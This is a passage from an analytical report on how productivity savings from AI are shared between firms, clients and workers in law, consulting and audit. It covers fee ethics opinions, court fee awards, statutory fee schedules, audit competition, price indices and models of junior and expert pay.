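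Several commentators have objected to ABA Formal Opinion 512. In the Thomson Reuters article *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, Josten (2025) accepts the limits on hourly billing but finds the limits on alternatives to it troubling. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* makes a similar distinction. The law firm Stinson argues that the market should settle what a reasonable flat fee is, as it did after earlier changes in technology.

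Virginia has taken the lawyers' side. The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state bar drafted and the court approved in November 2025, holds that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not automatically unreasonable. It treats time as one factor among several and gives three main reasons for not letting it decide the matter:

- Using AI well may take more skill, because the lawyer has to know when to use it, how to instruct it and how to spot its errors.
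- Clients pay for results, and a better result achieved faster is worth no less to them.
- The market may bring fees down over time, so the rule need not force lawyers to give up the whole gain at once.

The opinion concludes that the fee rule "does not equate reduced time with proportionally reduced fees".

The Virginia and ABA conclusions don't strictly contradict each other, though The Daily Record (2025) describes them as different. The ABA committee wrote that an unchanged fee *may* be unreasonable, and Virginia's position is that it is not *always* unreasonable. Under both, the firm could keep $12,000 on some matters but not on others. The two differ on how much the hours should count.

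Virginia's argument depends on clients being able to compare prices. Morgan Stanley, which plans to put most of its legal work through bidding or alternative fees, can find out what the work now costs by asking several firms. A person who needs a divorce may speak to only one or two lawyers, and if they still charge the old price, that person has no sign that the work has become cheaper. The ABA's position protects that client better, at least in theory.

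Virginia requires lawyers to explain their fees adequately, and its opinion notes that clients may need more explanation when AI greatly reduces the time a job takes. But the explanation it describes covers why the lawyer's skill and experience justify the fee, so a client could receive it without learning that the job took 14 hours.

### How often anyone enforces the rule

Lawyers are rarely disciplined for the size of a fee, and there seems to be no national count of such cases. Those who are sanctioned have usually charged a very large fee or taken money for work they never did.

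In 1996, the highest court in Massachusetts censured a lawyer, Laurence Fordham, for charging about $50,000 to defend a drunk-driving case. Fordham had worked the 227 hours he billed, and the client was acquitted. But he had never handled such a case, and his fee was several times what experienced lawyers charged. The court did not accept that the client should pay for the lawyer's education, and the ABA gives the same reason for not letting lawyers bill for AI training.

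A fixed fee of $12,000 for 14 hours of work is far less extreme. It comes to $857 an hour, less than the average standard rate at an Am Law 100 firm. A disciplinary board would also need to know how long the work took, and a firm working for a fixed fee may not record its hours.

Clients have other remedies. In California, for example, a client can require a lawyer to arbitrate a disputed fee. But clients have to suspect a problem first. The ethics opinions probably influence careful firms, which read them when drafting fee agreements, more than firms that intend to keep quiet about AI.

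### Fees awarded by courts

In some cases the losing side has to pay the winner's lawyers, and a judge decides how much. American courts usually start from the lodestar, the number of hours reasonably spent multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. The judge can leave out hours that were excessive or unnecessary.

Under this method, the losing side is the first to gain from AI. If the winner's lawyers spend 14 hours instead of 20, and the judge accepts $600 an hour, the loser pays $8,400 instead of $12,000. The winning client's bill falls by $3,600, but so does its reimbursement. The lawyers are in the same position as under ordinary hourly billing.

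The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in October 2026 that a losing party who suspects the other side's lawyers inflated their hours has to prove it. Flux Drive had sued several people over trade secrets, and a court in Colorado dismissed three of the defendants because it had no jurisdiction over them. State law then required Flux Drive to pay their legal fees. The company argued, among other things, that the fees should have been lower because the defendants' lawyers had used AI.

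McHugh (2026), writing for a unanimous panel in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong*, upheld the fees. *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the court accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, and therefore the fee. But lawyers still have to verify the cases they cite, and Flux Drive had offered no evidence that AI made the hours actually worked unreasonable. According to the defendants, Flux Drive could not identify any inflated time entry.

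Such evidence is hard to get because the lawyers who used the AI are the ones who know how long each task took. Disputing a fee can also increase it. The original award was $114,663, but Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award In Trade Secret Fight* puts the total at $183,000. The additional $68,000 or so was for legal work after the defendants first asked for their fees.

In November 2026 the same court also adopted a rule requiring a person to review every filing that uses AI, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. If that review takes two of the six hours saved, the matter takes 16 hours and the loser's bill falls to $9,600 instead of $8,400. Colliander cites the researcher Joshua Yuvaraj, who argues that the work of checking AI's output often cancels the time it saves in legal work. In the trials with law students, who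 had less at stake, AI saved time even after the students' own checking.

Flux Drive argued that lawyers who had used AI billed too many hours. A loser could also argue that the winner's lawyers should have used AI but did not. If the judge agreed, the loser would pay for 14 hours, and the firm or its client would bear the cost of the other six. An Ontario judge took roughly this view in 2018, well before ChatGPT. Khoury reports that the judge struck out a $900 charge for legal research and suggested that AI could have done the work. In England, however, a Patents Court judge in 2026 rejected the argument that a party's budget for disclosure (finding and handing over documents) should be cut because AI should make it cheaper. Lee writes that the judge's reasons were similar to the Tenth Circuit's.

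Judges do reduce hours when they can see that a shortcut was available. The Ninth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, upheld a decision to halve a fee of $9,661 for 30.7 hours of work. The lawyer had represented the same client before and could paste much of the earlier brief into the new one. The new brief also contained a long account of medical evidence that the court had told the parties to leave out. The case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to AI once judges have a clear idea of how long an AI-assisted brief should take. Billing data and trials of AI tools could eventually show them.

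A firm cannot easily make up for the lost hours by asking the court for a higher rate. LawFuel's *BigLaw Billing Rates Hit $3,000 as Judge Pushes Back* (2026) describes a judge who cut a partner's rate from $3,000 an hour to $1,600, although the firm still collected $22.67 million. Lawyers also cannot use a chatbot to prove market rates. ABA Journal's *Use of ChatGPT to support fee bid is 'utterly and unusually unpersuasive'* quotes a New York judge who halved another firm's fee request in 2024. But judges look to the rates that comparable lawyers charge, so if AI leads most firms to raise their rates, court awards will rise too.

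### Fees set by law

When the law sets a fee without regard to time, the lawyer keeps any saving from working faster until the law changes. Germany has one of the oldest and most detailed such systems. Its statute on lawyers' pay sets a basic fee according to the value in dispute and multiplies it by a factor for each stage of the case. For an ordinary lawsuit that goes to a hearing, the factors are 1.3 for conducting the case and 1.2 for the hearing, or 2.5 in total.

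For a €10,000 claim, the basic fee has been €652 since June 2025, and the lawyer earns 2.5 times that, or €1,630, before tax and expenses. If the case takes ten hours, the lawyer earns €163 an hour. If AI cuts the work to seven hours, that rises to €233. For a €100,000 claim, the total is about €4,390, only 2.7 times as much. Large claims therefore partly subsidise small ones only if the large claims take less than 2.7 times the work.

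German lawyers can agree with clients on fees above the schedule, and large commercial firms generally charge by the hour. In court cases, however, lawyers usually can't charge less than the schedule. A lawyer whose costs have fallen by a quarter therefore can't win court work from competitors by lowering the price, but can still offer quicker or better service. Some competition comes from outside the profession. Online companies registered as debt collectors pursue claims, such as compensation for delayed flights, for a percentage of the money recovered.

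The German parliament has usually changed the schedule to keep up with rising costs. It raised these fees by about 10% in 2021 and 6% in 2025. It could pass savings from AI to clients without cutting fees, by waiting longer before the next increase and letting inflation reduce their real value.

England's fixed recoverable costs limit how much the loser pays toward the winner's legal fees. They don't limit what the winner's lawyer charges. Since October 2023 they have applied to most civil claims worth up to £100,000, and the amount depends on the claim's value, its complexity and the stage at which it ends. Suppose the fixed amount for the 20-hour matter is $8,000. Before AI, the winning client pays its lawyer $12,000 and recovers $8,000, leaving it $4,000 out of pocket. With AI and hourly billing, the bill falls to $8,400 and the client is only $400 out of pocket. But if the lawyer has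 agreed to accept whatever the loser pays, the client pays nothing with or without AI, and the lawyer keeps the saving of $1,600. The loser pays $8,000 in all these cases, and gains only if the authorities lower the fixed amounts.

In the United States, most lawyers who help people claim Social Security disability benefits work under a fee cap. If the claim succeeds, the lawyer gets 25% of the overdue benefits, up to a limit that the government raised to $9,200 in November 2024. The fee doesn't depend on hours worked, so a lawyer who uses AI to summarise hundreds of pages of medical records earns the same fee in less time.

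The cap stayed at $6,000 from 2009 to 2022, while consumer prices rose by more than a third, so the real value of a capped fee fell by over a quarter. AI reduces the firm's cost by about the same proportion in the 20-hour example (from $6,000 to $4,400). If a similar freeze coincided with a saving of that size, claimants would get the gain and lawyers would be no worse off.

When a disability claim reaches federal court, a judge has to approve the lawyer's fee, which can be up to 25% of the overdue benefits. In *Gisbrecht v. Barnhart* (2002), the US Supreme Court told judges to consider reducing the fee when the benefits are large compared with the time the lawyer spent. A $12,000 fee looks more like a windfall for 14 hours of work than for 20. A lawyer who saves time with AI therefore runs a greater risk that the judge will cut the fee, which would pass part of the gain to the client.

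### Minimum fees

A minimum fee prevents competition from passing the gain on to clients. If AI lowers the cost of the 20-hour matter by $1,600, rival firms could charge $10,400 and earn as much as before, but a legal minimum of $12,000 prevents them from doing so. The firm may not keep the whole $1,600, because firms can still compete on service or spend more on attracting clients, but the client's bill stays the same.

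American bar associations used to publish schedules of minimum fees. In the early 1970s Lewis and Ruth Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check who legally owned it. The first lawyer they asked quoted the fee in the county bar's schedule, 1% of the value of the property. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would do it for less. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the US Supreme Court ruled that the schedule was illegal price fixing.

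Fifty years after *Goldfarb*, the Virginia State Bar, which lost that case, drafted the state's opinion on AI and fixed fees. The opinion permits a lawyer to keep the old fee but does not stop a rival from charging less. If a local bar association instead told its members to hold their fees steady after adopting AI, it would risk an antitrust suit like *Goldfarb*.

Italy has moved in the opposite direction. It abolished compulsory minimum fees in 2006, but a 2023 law requires large clients to pay professionals "fair compensation". The law covers banks, insurers, public bodies and companies with more than 50 employees or more than €10 million in revenue. Government tables based on the value and stage of a case determine what is fair. A lawyer who has agreed to less can ask a court to raise the fee, and professional bodies can discipline members who accept too little.

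This law covers the clients best able to bargain for a share of AI savings. If a bank asked Italian firms to bid for its lawsuits, as Citigroup has asked its firms to do, it could not safely accept a bid below the minimum fee. Small businesses and individuals, whom the law does not cover, can still negotiate a low fee but have much less bargaining power.

Most evidence on the effects of removing such rules comes from property work, and none of it involves AI. From 1999, the Netherlands phased out fixed fees for notaries, who handle property transfers and family documents such as wills. A 2005 review by Kuijpers, Noailly and Vollaard for the Dutch government's economic research bureau found that prices moved closer to the cost of each service. Fees for transferring expensive homes fell, but fees for cheap homes and family documents rose, because profits on expensive homes had subsidised the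 other work under the fixed fees.

England's experience is less direct evidence, because the reform concerned who could do the work. In the 1980s the government ended solicitors' monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property. Simon Domberger and Avrom Sherr reported in 1989 that solicitors' fees had fallen and clients were more satisfied, even though few competitors had yet entered the market. Later research by Frank Stephen, James Love and Alan Paterson suggested that price competition faded once solicitors and their new rivals got used to each other.

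Both cases involved standard work whose price clients could easily compare. Removing a minimum fee would probably pass AI savings on to clients fastest for work like that, and would help them much less in a complicated lawsuit. Evidence on how Italy's 2023 law has affected prices is still lacking.

### Contingency fees

Suppose the 20-hour matter is an injury claim worth $36,000 and the lawyer takes a third, or $12,000. When the work falls to 14 hours, the client still gets $24,000 and the firm keeps the $1,600 saving, as it would with a fixed fee. The client would get that saving only if the lawyer's share fell from 33.3% to 28.9%.

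Competition could lower the percentage, but so far it has done little to. A third has long been the most common share in American injury cases, whether a case is easy or hard. In a 2013 article, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom argued that decades of heavy advertising by injury lawyers had not lowered their percentages. An injured person usually hires a lawyer only once or twice in a lifetime, pays nothing up front and can't tell whether a lawyer who charges 25% will recover as much as one who charges 33%. A weaker lawyer who settled for a few thousand dollars less would wipe out the benefit of the lower percentage.

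Firms may compete for cases in other ways. If each claim brings in $1,600 more profit, every firm can afford to spend up to $1,600 more to find one. The gain could then go to television stations, search engines and lawyers who refer cases for a share of the fee. Firms' profits would be about the same as before, and injured people would see more advertisements.

Some clients would gain even if the lawyer's percentage stayed the same. Ignoring the risk of losing, a lawyer who takes a third needs a claim of at least $18,000 to cover $6,000 in costs. With AI, costs fall to $4,400, so a claim of $13,200 is enough. People with claims between those amounts could now find a lawyer.

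Legislators can also lower the percentage directly. For example, when someone claims compensation for a federal employee's negligence, federal law limits the lawyer's share to 20% if the agency settles before a lawsuit is filed and 25% after.

In class actions, where thousands of people share one set of lawyers, the judge sets the fee. Lawyers for the authors and publishers who settled a copyright case against Anthropic for $1.5 billion received $101 million, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. That is 6.7% of the settlement, below the usual third. Judges often check the percentage against the lodestar. In the example, a $12,000 fee equals the lodestar when the work takes 20 hours, but is 1.43 times as much when it takes 14. A judge who thought that multiple too high could reduce the fee, and the class members would receive the difference.

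### Who gains first under each rule

| Rule | Who gains first when 20 hours become 14 | What would move the gain onward |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly fee for actual time only | Client | Higher hourly rates would return it to the firm |
| Fixed fee, strict reading of ABA Opinion 512 | Client, if anyone enforces it | Weak enforcement would leave it with the firm |
| Fixed fee, Virginia's opinion | Firm | Competing bids would pass it to clients |
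| Court-awarded fee (hours × rate) | Losing opponent | Higher market rates would return it to the winner's lawyers |
| Germany's statutory schedule | Lawyer | A lower or frozen schedule would pass it to whoever pays the fee |
| England's fixed recoverable costs | Client who pays by the hour, or lawyer who accepts the fixed amount | Lower fixed amounts would pass it to the losing opponent |
| US Social Security fee cap | Lawyer | A frozen cap, or a judge's reduction in federal court, would pass it to claimants |
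| Minimum fee, as in Italy | Lawyer | Repeal would let clients bargain for it |
| Contingency fee | Lawyer | Lower percentages would pass it to clients, and competition for cases could pass it to advertisers and referrers |

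## Consulting and audit, where no comparable fee code applies

Management consultants need no licence, and no professional rule forbids them from charging an unreasonable fee. If lawyers' fee rules strongly affect who gains from AI, consulting prices should respond to AI differently from legal prices.

Audit falls between the two. Auditors need a licence, and the law requires many companies to buy an audit. But the ethics rules on audit fees deal mainly with fees that would compromise the auditor's independence or are too low to pay for careful work. The Big Four (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) dominate the audit of large companies and also sell a great deal of consulting.

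### A saving lasts until the next bid

Consultants charge by the day, by the project or by the result. Suppose a firm puts six consultants on a cost-cutting project for 40 working days. At $2,000 a day each, the firm charges $480,000 and spends half of that on staff. If AI saves a quarter of the time, about what consultants in the BCG trial saved on the shoe launch, the work falls from 240 consultant-days to 180.

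If the client pays by the day, its bill falls by $120,000 and the firm's profit falls by $60,000, counting staff costs only for the days worked. If the price is fixed, the firm keeps the $60,000 it saves on staff, less the cost of the tool, and has no duty to tell the client about the saving.

The firm keeps the saving until the client next asks for bids. A rival with the same tools could then charge $420,000 and earn as much as firms did before AI. In the textbook model with a few identical firms, two bidders would bring the price down to $440,000 and four to $432,000. A client that buys a similar project every year therefore gets most of the saving within a year or so, while a client with a five-year contract may wait five years for it.

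Competition passes on less of the gain when clients can more easily do without the work. A company can postpone a strategy review but not a lawsuit, so demand for consulting is probably more sensitive to price. In the competitive formula, raising the demand elasticity from 0.5 to 2 cuts pass-through from 80% to 50% if the supply elasticity stays at 2. But consulting is easier to enter than law, and if that raises the supply elasticity to 8, pass-through returns to 80%.

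AI vendors are among the firms that can enter the consulting market. *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving into advisory work. To sell legal advice in most American states, the company would first have to get round the rules on who may own a law firm and who may practise law.

Bids for consulting work are hard to compare, though, because two proposals for a growth strategy may promise quite different things. Some buyers compare daily rates instead. Chinese companies still do this, according to the commentary *方法论没有死，价格死了* (李, 2026). In its example, a firm that bids $432,000 for 180 days of work, or $2,400 a day, would lose to a rival that charges $2,000 a day for 240 days, even though the rival's total is $48,000 higher.

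### Fees tied to results

With a results-based fee, the consultant's pay depends on whether the client reaches an agreed goal. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of saving the client $5 million and a 40% chance of saving nothing. Instead of a fixed $480,000, the firm charges $180,000 plus a tenth of whatever the client saves. It receives $680,000 if the project succeeds and $180,000 if it fails, for an average of $480,000.

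| Effect of AI on the project | Fixed fee: firm | Fixed fee: client | Results-based fee: firm | Results-based fee: client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days saved, chance of success still 60% | +$60,000 | $0 | +$60,000 | $0 |
| 60 days saved, chance rises to 70% | +$60,000 | +$500,000 | +$110,000 | +$450,000 |
| 60 days saved, chance falls to 50% | +$60,000 | −$500,000 | +$10,000 | −$450,000 |

*Average gain or loss compared with the same contract before AI, ignoring the cost of the tool.*

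The client gets none of the time saving under either fee. A results-based fee divides only the change in quality, and the firm takes a tenth of any improvement or damage.

That tenth gives the firm some reason to check AI's work. Each percentage point off the chance of success costs the firm $5,000, so using AI stops paying once the chance falls by more than 12 points. The 19-point drop on the brand case in the BCG trial would have deterred the firm. But for the firm and client together, each point costs $50,000, so AI stops paying after a drop of only 1.2 points. So a firm looking after its own profit would still accept many errors that are bad for the client.

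The firm also takes on risk. Before AI, it makes $440,000 if the project succeeds and loses $60,000 if it fails. A firm with a hundred such contracts can expect roughly 60 successes, while a firm with two has a 16% chance that both fail. Results-based fees therefore suit large firms better. AI makes these fees safer to offer because it cuts staff costs to $180,000, so the firm breaks even if the project fails.

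McKinsey is the best-known example of a firm that charges by results. In November 2025 Michael Birshan, who heads its business in the UK, Ireland and Israel, told reporters that about a quarter of its global fees came from such arrangements, according to *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*. Some fixed charges remain, and the practice is older than generative AI. In January 2026 McKinsey and Amazon's cloud business set up a joint group that charges by results for transformation projects worth more than $1 billion.

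The quarter is McKinsey's own figure, and the share at other firms is much lower. Professional services firms get an average of 3% of their revenue from results-based fees, according to data that 李 cites from TSIA, a research company that serves technology firms. The median is zero, so at least half of the firms earn nothing this way. In a mid-2026 survey by HFS Research, 76% of corporate buyers were open to paying by results or sharing gains, but only 5% had signed such a contract.

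Measurement is a large part of the problem. Fewer than 10% of the firms TSIA asked record the client's starting position before a project. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of a saving is due to the consultants. If the client's costs would have fallen by $2 million anyway because raw materials got cheaper, the firm in the example would collect $200,000 for a saving it didn't produce. TSIA's Thomas Lah suggests that firms avoid results-based fees unless they know their own cost of delivery, can agree with the client in advance on what counts as finished, and know what the client currently spends on the task.

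### Revenue and staff

Consulting firms publish less about their prices than law firms do, and their revenue figures mix price with volume. Accenture, a listed company, discloses the most. Its revenue rose 7% in the year to August 2025 while its headcount rose 0.6%, to 779,273, according to Outlook Business' *Accenture's FY25 Revenue Up 7% YoY*. Revenue per employee therefore rose about 6%, which could mean Accenture is keeping some of the gain from AI. But year-end headcount is a rough measure, since Accenture had employed more people a quarter earlier.

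Accenture also sells AI projects, and its revenue from them tripled to $2.7 billion. That increase equals more than a third of its growth for the year. BCG told investors that it expected AI work to grow from about 20% of its revenue in 2024 to 40% by 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Reaching 40% would show that clients pay well for help with AI, but it would not show who keeps the time saved on an ordinary strategy project.

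Growth has been slower than at large American law firms. *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) reports that Accenture's revenue rose 5.6% to $18.7 billion in the quarter to May 2026, but that new bookings were weaker than expected, particularly in managed services. In that business Accenture runs a client's computer systems or back office under contracts that often last years, so a firm can keep savings longest there and clients have the most to ask for at renewal. Weak bookings might mean that clients are holding out for lower prices, but they might equally mean that clients are cutting back in general.

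The Big Four reported revenue growth for 2025 of about 3% at PwC, 4% at EY and 5% at Deloitte and KPMG. PwC grew with several thousand fewer people than the year before. McKinsey has shrunk from about 45,000 employees to 40,000 and plans to cut roughly a tenth of the jobs that do not involve clients, according to 李. If McKinsey's revenue held steady, revenue per person rose by an eighth. But the firm had more than doubled in size over the decade to 2022, and some of the cuts would probably have come without AI.

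李 argues that AI has so far led consultancies to cut staff without changing how they charge. This fits the theory for fixed-price work, in which a firm profits from saved time by employing fewer people. Accenture announced an $865 million restructuring in September 2025, but that figure is a cost, and any profit from the restructuring would come later.

### Pressure from companies and governments

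By August 2026 companies were demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four as their share of AI productivity gains, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026), much as Wall Street banks were doing with their law firms. These demands do not show that prices have fallen, and consulting has no equivalent of the invoice data that LexisNexis collects from legal departments.

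Governments have pushed consulting firms harder for savings, mostly for reasons other than AI. In early 2025 the US General Services Administration, which manages much of the federal government's buying, told ten of its largest consulting suppliers to justify their contracts and propose savings. The aim was to cut federal spending, whether or not the suppliers used AI. Accenture gets about 8% of its revenue from federal work. Delays and cancellations of that work took about 0.2 percentage points off its growth in fiscal 2025, according to The Star's *Accenture beats revenue estimates, plans $865 million restructuring amid AI shift* (2025).

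The British government also promised to spend less on consultants. Yet *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), using data from the research company Tussell, reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had awarded the Big Four more than £1.5 billion in contracts for the year, compared with £1.04 billion in all of 2025. The firms had won more only in 2020, at the height of the pandemic. A single contract for training civil servants accounts for £456 million, and most of Deloitte's £650 million was for technology work. These totals do not show whether the government paid less for any given job, but by awarding more work while promising cuts, it has given the firms little reason to fear for their revenue.

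The clearest case of a client getting money back involved a complaint about errors. Deloitte charged the Australian government A$440,000 for a 237-page review of a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. After the report came out in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model, and the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department that commissioned the review said its substance and recommendations had not changed.

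The department had accepted and published the report without spotting the errors. An outsider found them because the report was public and he knew the subject. Most consulting reports are confidential, so similar mistakes elsewhere could easily go unnoticed. A partial refund for bad work also doesn't give the client a share of the time AI saves on good work.

Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, sees such failures at large firms as a warning about using AI in audits. The risk of an undetected error is, if anything, greater in audits, because investors see the auditor's short opinion on the accounts but never the working papers behind it.

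### Why audit clients have a weak hand

A publicly traded American company must have its accounts audited every year. If the price is high, it cannot skip the audit or have its own staff do it, as it could with contracts. It therefore depends on competition between audit firms to keep fees down, and there are few firms to choose from. The Big Four received 69% of all audit fees paid by companies registered with the US securities regulator in fiscal 2025, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026), and their share has barely moved in 20 years.

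Independence rules further reduce the number of firms that can bid for an audit. A firm may not audit a finance system it designed or accounts its staff helped prepare. Suppose a multinational considers only the Big Four. One is its current auditor, another runs its accounting software, and a third earns $10 million a year advising it on strategy. The third could give up that work to bid for the audit, but it would have little reason to for a fee of $8 million, about the median for a company in the S&P 500. That leaves the fourth firm as the current auditor's only possible rival.

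Whether this last rival bids can determine who gets the savings from AI. Suppose the audit would cost any firm $6 million, and changing auditors would cost the company $2 million in staff time. If the rival is willing to work at cost, the present auditor can charge up to $8 million before the company would save money by switching. If AI cuts every firm's cost by $1 million, that limit falls to $7 million and the company gets the whole saving. Without a rival, nothing forces the auditor to lower its $8 million fee.

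Auditors cannot offer results-based fees either. American and British rules forbid fees that depend on what an audit finds, because an auditor paid for a clean report would have a reason to write one.

Companies may also go many years without putting the audit out to bid. Britain requires large listed companies to do so at least every ten years, but the United States has no such requirement. *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving*, from FERF, the research arm of an association of finance executives, reports a survey of 95 finance professionals conducted between September 2025 and January 2026. It found that 51% had been with the same auditor for more than a decade and 67% were not considering a change. One respondent held a competitive review and stayed with the same auditor, but got 25% to 30% off the fee. This is a single case, but it suggests that the threat of leaving can lower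 the fee even when the client stays.

KPMG has used the same threat as a client. In 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates the national firms, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on savings from AI or risk losing the job. This account comes from people familiar with the talks, who spoke to the Financial Times; The Irish Times carried the article as *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The audit fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000.

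KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so it is unclear how much of the 14% was due to AI. Few clients could copy KPMG, because it knows how long an audit takes and an entity with a $400,000 audit can choose among many mid-sized firms. When asked about its own pricing, KPMG said that AI brings extra costs as well as efficiencies, and that it will probably have its most powerful effect on audit quality.

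KPMG may be right about quality. Auditors who used to test a sample of transactions can now use software to test them all, and regulators inspect audits for thoroughness rather than speed. If KPMG is right, much of the benefit would go to investors, who rely on the accounts but don't negotiate the fee. Finance professionals in the FERF survey split evenly on whether AI had improved audits so far, and some asked where the savings were going.

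Firms are not passing most of the savings on to clients through lower fees. American audit fees reached a record $18.7 billion in fiscal 2025, even though the number of companies reporting them fell to its lowest in 20 years. The average company's total payments to its auditor rose 7%, to $3.36 million, partly because smaller companies have dropped out of the figures. In Europe, average audit fees rose in every country but one in the latest year Ideagen surveyed.

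### Measured prices in the three professions

The best available check on all these claims is the US producer price index, a monthly government survey of the prices sellers receive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) covers consulting as a whole, and the bureau's *Administrative and General Management Consulting Services* and *Process, Physical Distribution, and Logistics Consulting Services* cover two branches of it.

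| Service | Period | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Management and technical consulting | September 2025 to September 2026 | −5.8% |
| General management consulting | June to October 2026 | −5.4% |
| Logistics consulting | July to August 2026 | −22.1% |
| Financial auditing | May to September 2025 | +3.1% |
| Financial auditing | January to May 2026 | −0.3% |
| Legal services | March 2025 to March 2026 | +7.5% |
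| Lawyers' offices | June to October 2026 | +0.1% |

Consulting clients appear to be doing much better than legal clients only if the comparison includes August 2026, when the consulting price index fell 9.3% in one month. That month accounts for nearly all of the drop in consulting prices. In the year to July, prices had risen 6.1%, and the market looked much like law.

A one-month drop of that size is unlikely to come from AI, which spreads through an industry gradually. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that it came with a much larger fall in logistics consulting, which could reflect a few large contracts or a change in the firms surveyed. The consulting index has moved abruptly before. The bureau's longer data series shows a 17.8% jump in January 2021, and the index fell 6.6% in July 2025. General management consulting is closer to what McKinsey and BCG sell, and its prices fell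 more evenly, by about 3% in each of July and August. That decline is more interesting, but it covers only two months, when private companies were cutting back on consultants.

The index can also miss savings, because for work sold by time it may in practice follow the rate charged for staff time. If a law firm charges 7.5% more an hour but needs 20% fewer hours, the client's bill falls by 14% while the measured price rises.

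The lack of a fee code has therefore not visibly sent more of the gain to consulting clients, but the data are too thin to rule out such an effect. Audit is a more telling comparison, because its clients have no reasonable-fee rule either and their fees have kept rising. This suggests that the number of willing bidders matters more than the rule, which does little for large companies even in law.

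The ban on lawyers billing for hours not worked makes a difference, at least for a time, because a legal client paying by the hour gets the saving from AI at once, while a consulting client with a fixed price has to wait for the next round of bids. Governments buy many of the same consulting services every few years and keep the old contracts, so they could compare the price of the same job before and after AI.

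## How the gains are shared inside the firm

In several trials, AI helped weaker or less experienced workers most. But performing better does not automatically raise their pay, because a firm has little reason to pay a junior much more than what it would cost to hire another. If AI helps every competent junior write a good memo, each of them produces more but is easier to replace.

Suppose a strong junior's memos score 6 out of 7, a weaker junior's score 4, and the firm pays the strong junior $20,000 a year more for the two-point difference. With AI, the scores rise to 6.5 and 6. The weaker junior has improved by two points, but anyone the firm might hire instead would improve too. The strong junior's lead has shrunk to half a point, worth $5,000 at the old rate of $10,000 a point. Whether juniors as a group earn more depends on how many juniors firms want to hire and how many people can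 do the job. Large American law firms tend to pay associates by seniority, so an associate who improves faster than classmates usually earns the same salary as they do.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) argues that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Most jobs mix expert tasks, which few people can do, with inexpert ones. If automation removes the inexpert tasks, workers spend their time on the expert ones, fewer people qualify and pay rises. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment grows.

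Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk who lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but kept the problem-solving, and between 1980 and 2018 their wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping and price calculations but kept the counting and stocking, and over the same period their wages fell 13% while their numbers rose 175%. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, using the specialised vocabulary in job descriptions to measure expertise.

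The same task can be expert work for one person and a chore for another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply this to software. Basic coding is a distraction for a senior engineer but the main skill a junior has to sell, so the same AI tool may raise senior pay and lower entry-level pay. Similarly, a law partner is glad to be rid of research memos, but they are much of a first-year associate's job.

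*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that the expertise a job requires also depends on regulation, such as licensing. Unlike software, law requires a license, so someone who can now write a good memo with AI still needs to qualify as a lawyer before a firm can hire them as an associate. This protects junior lawyers from new competitors, a protection junior consultants lack, but neither group is protected if firms need fewer juniors.

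### Experts who solve what juniors cannot

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm in which juniors attempt the work and take the problems they cannot solve to an expert. The number of juniors one expert can support is

juniors per expert = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems a junior can solve alone, and h is the time the expert needs for each question, as a fraction of the time a junior spends on a problem. If z is 0.6 and h is 0.5, an expert can support 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5 juniors.

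Suppose the expert can solve 90% of problems, so each junior on the team solves 0.9 problems on average. If each junior earns the value of 0.7 problems, the expert keeps 0.2 from each of the five, or 1.0 in total. Both earn more than they would by working alone, when a junior would solve 0.6 problems and the expert 0.9.

Now suppose firms can rent plenty of AI agents that also solve 60% of problems. In the model, the rent settles at what an agent can produce alone, which is 0.6. An expert with five agents keeps 0.3 from each and earns 1.5, which is 50% more than before. Human juniors who are no better than the agents also have to accept 0.6, a 14% drop in their income.

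The result changes if the AI can only give advice. It then answers questions that juniors would otherwise have to take to an expert, without competing with them for the work, and the least knowledgeable people gain most. Ide and Talamàs use this difference to explain why studies of AI have reached different conclusions about who benefits. The trials with lawyers and consultants mostly gave AI to a person who remained responsible for the task, so they provide little evidence about the pay of juniors who compete with agents.

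Ide and Talamàs place legal tools like Harvey between the two cases, because they can review documents but cannot deal with clients or argue in court. Since they wrote in early 2025, AI agents have become better at finishing work alone, which moves law closer to the case that favors experts. That may not last if agents come to know as much as today's experts. In the model, the least knowledgeable people would then gain again because expert help is cheap, while the weakest experts would go back to routine work.

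The model assumes that everyone finds work and that nobody's knowledge changes, so it cannot show whether firms will stop hiring juniors or what happens if juniors stop learning.

### Tasks that are hard to separate

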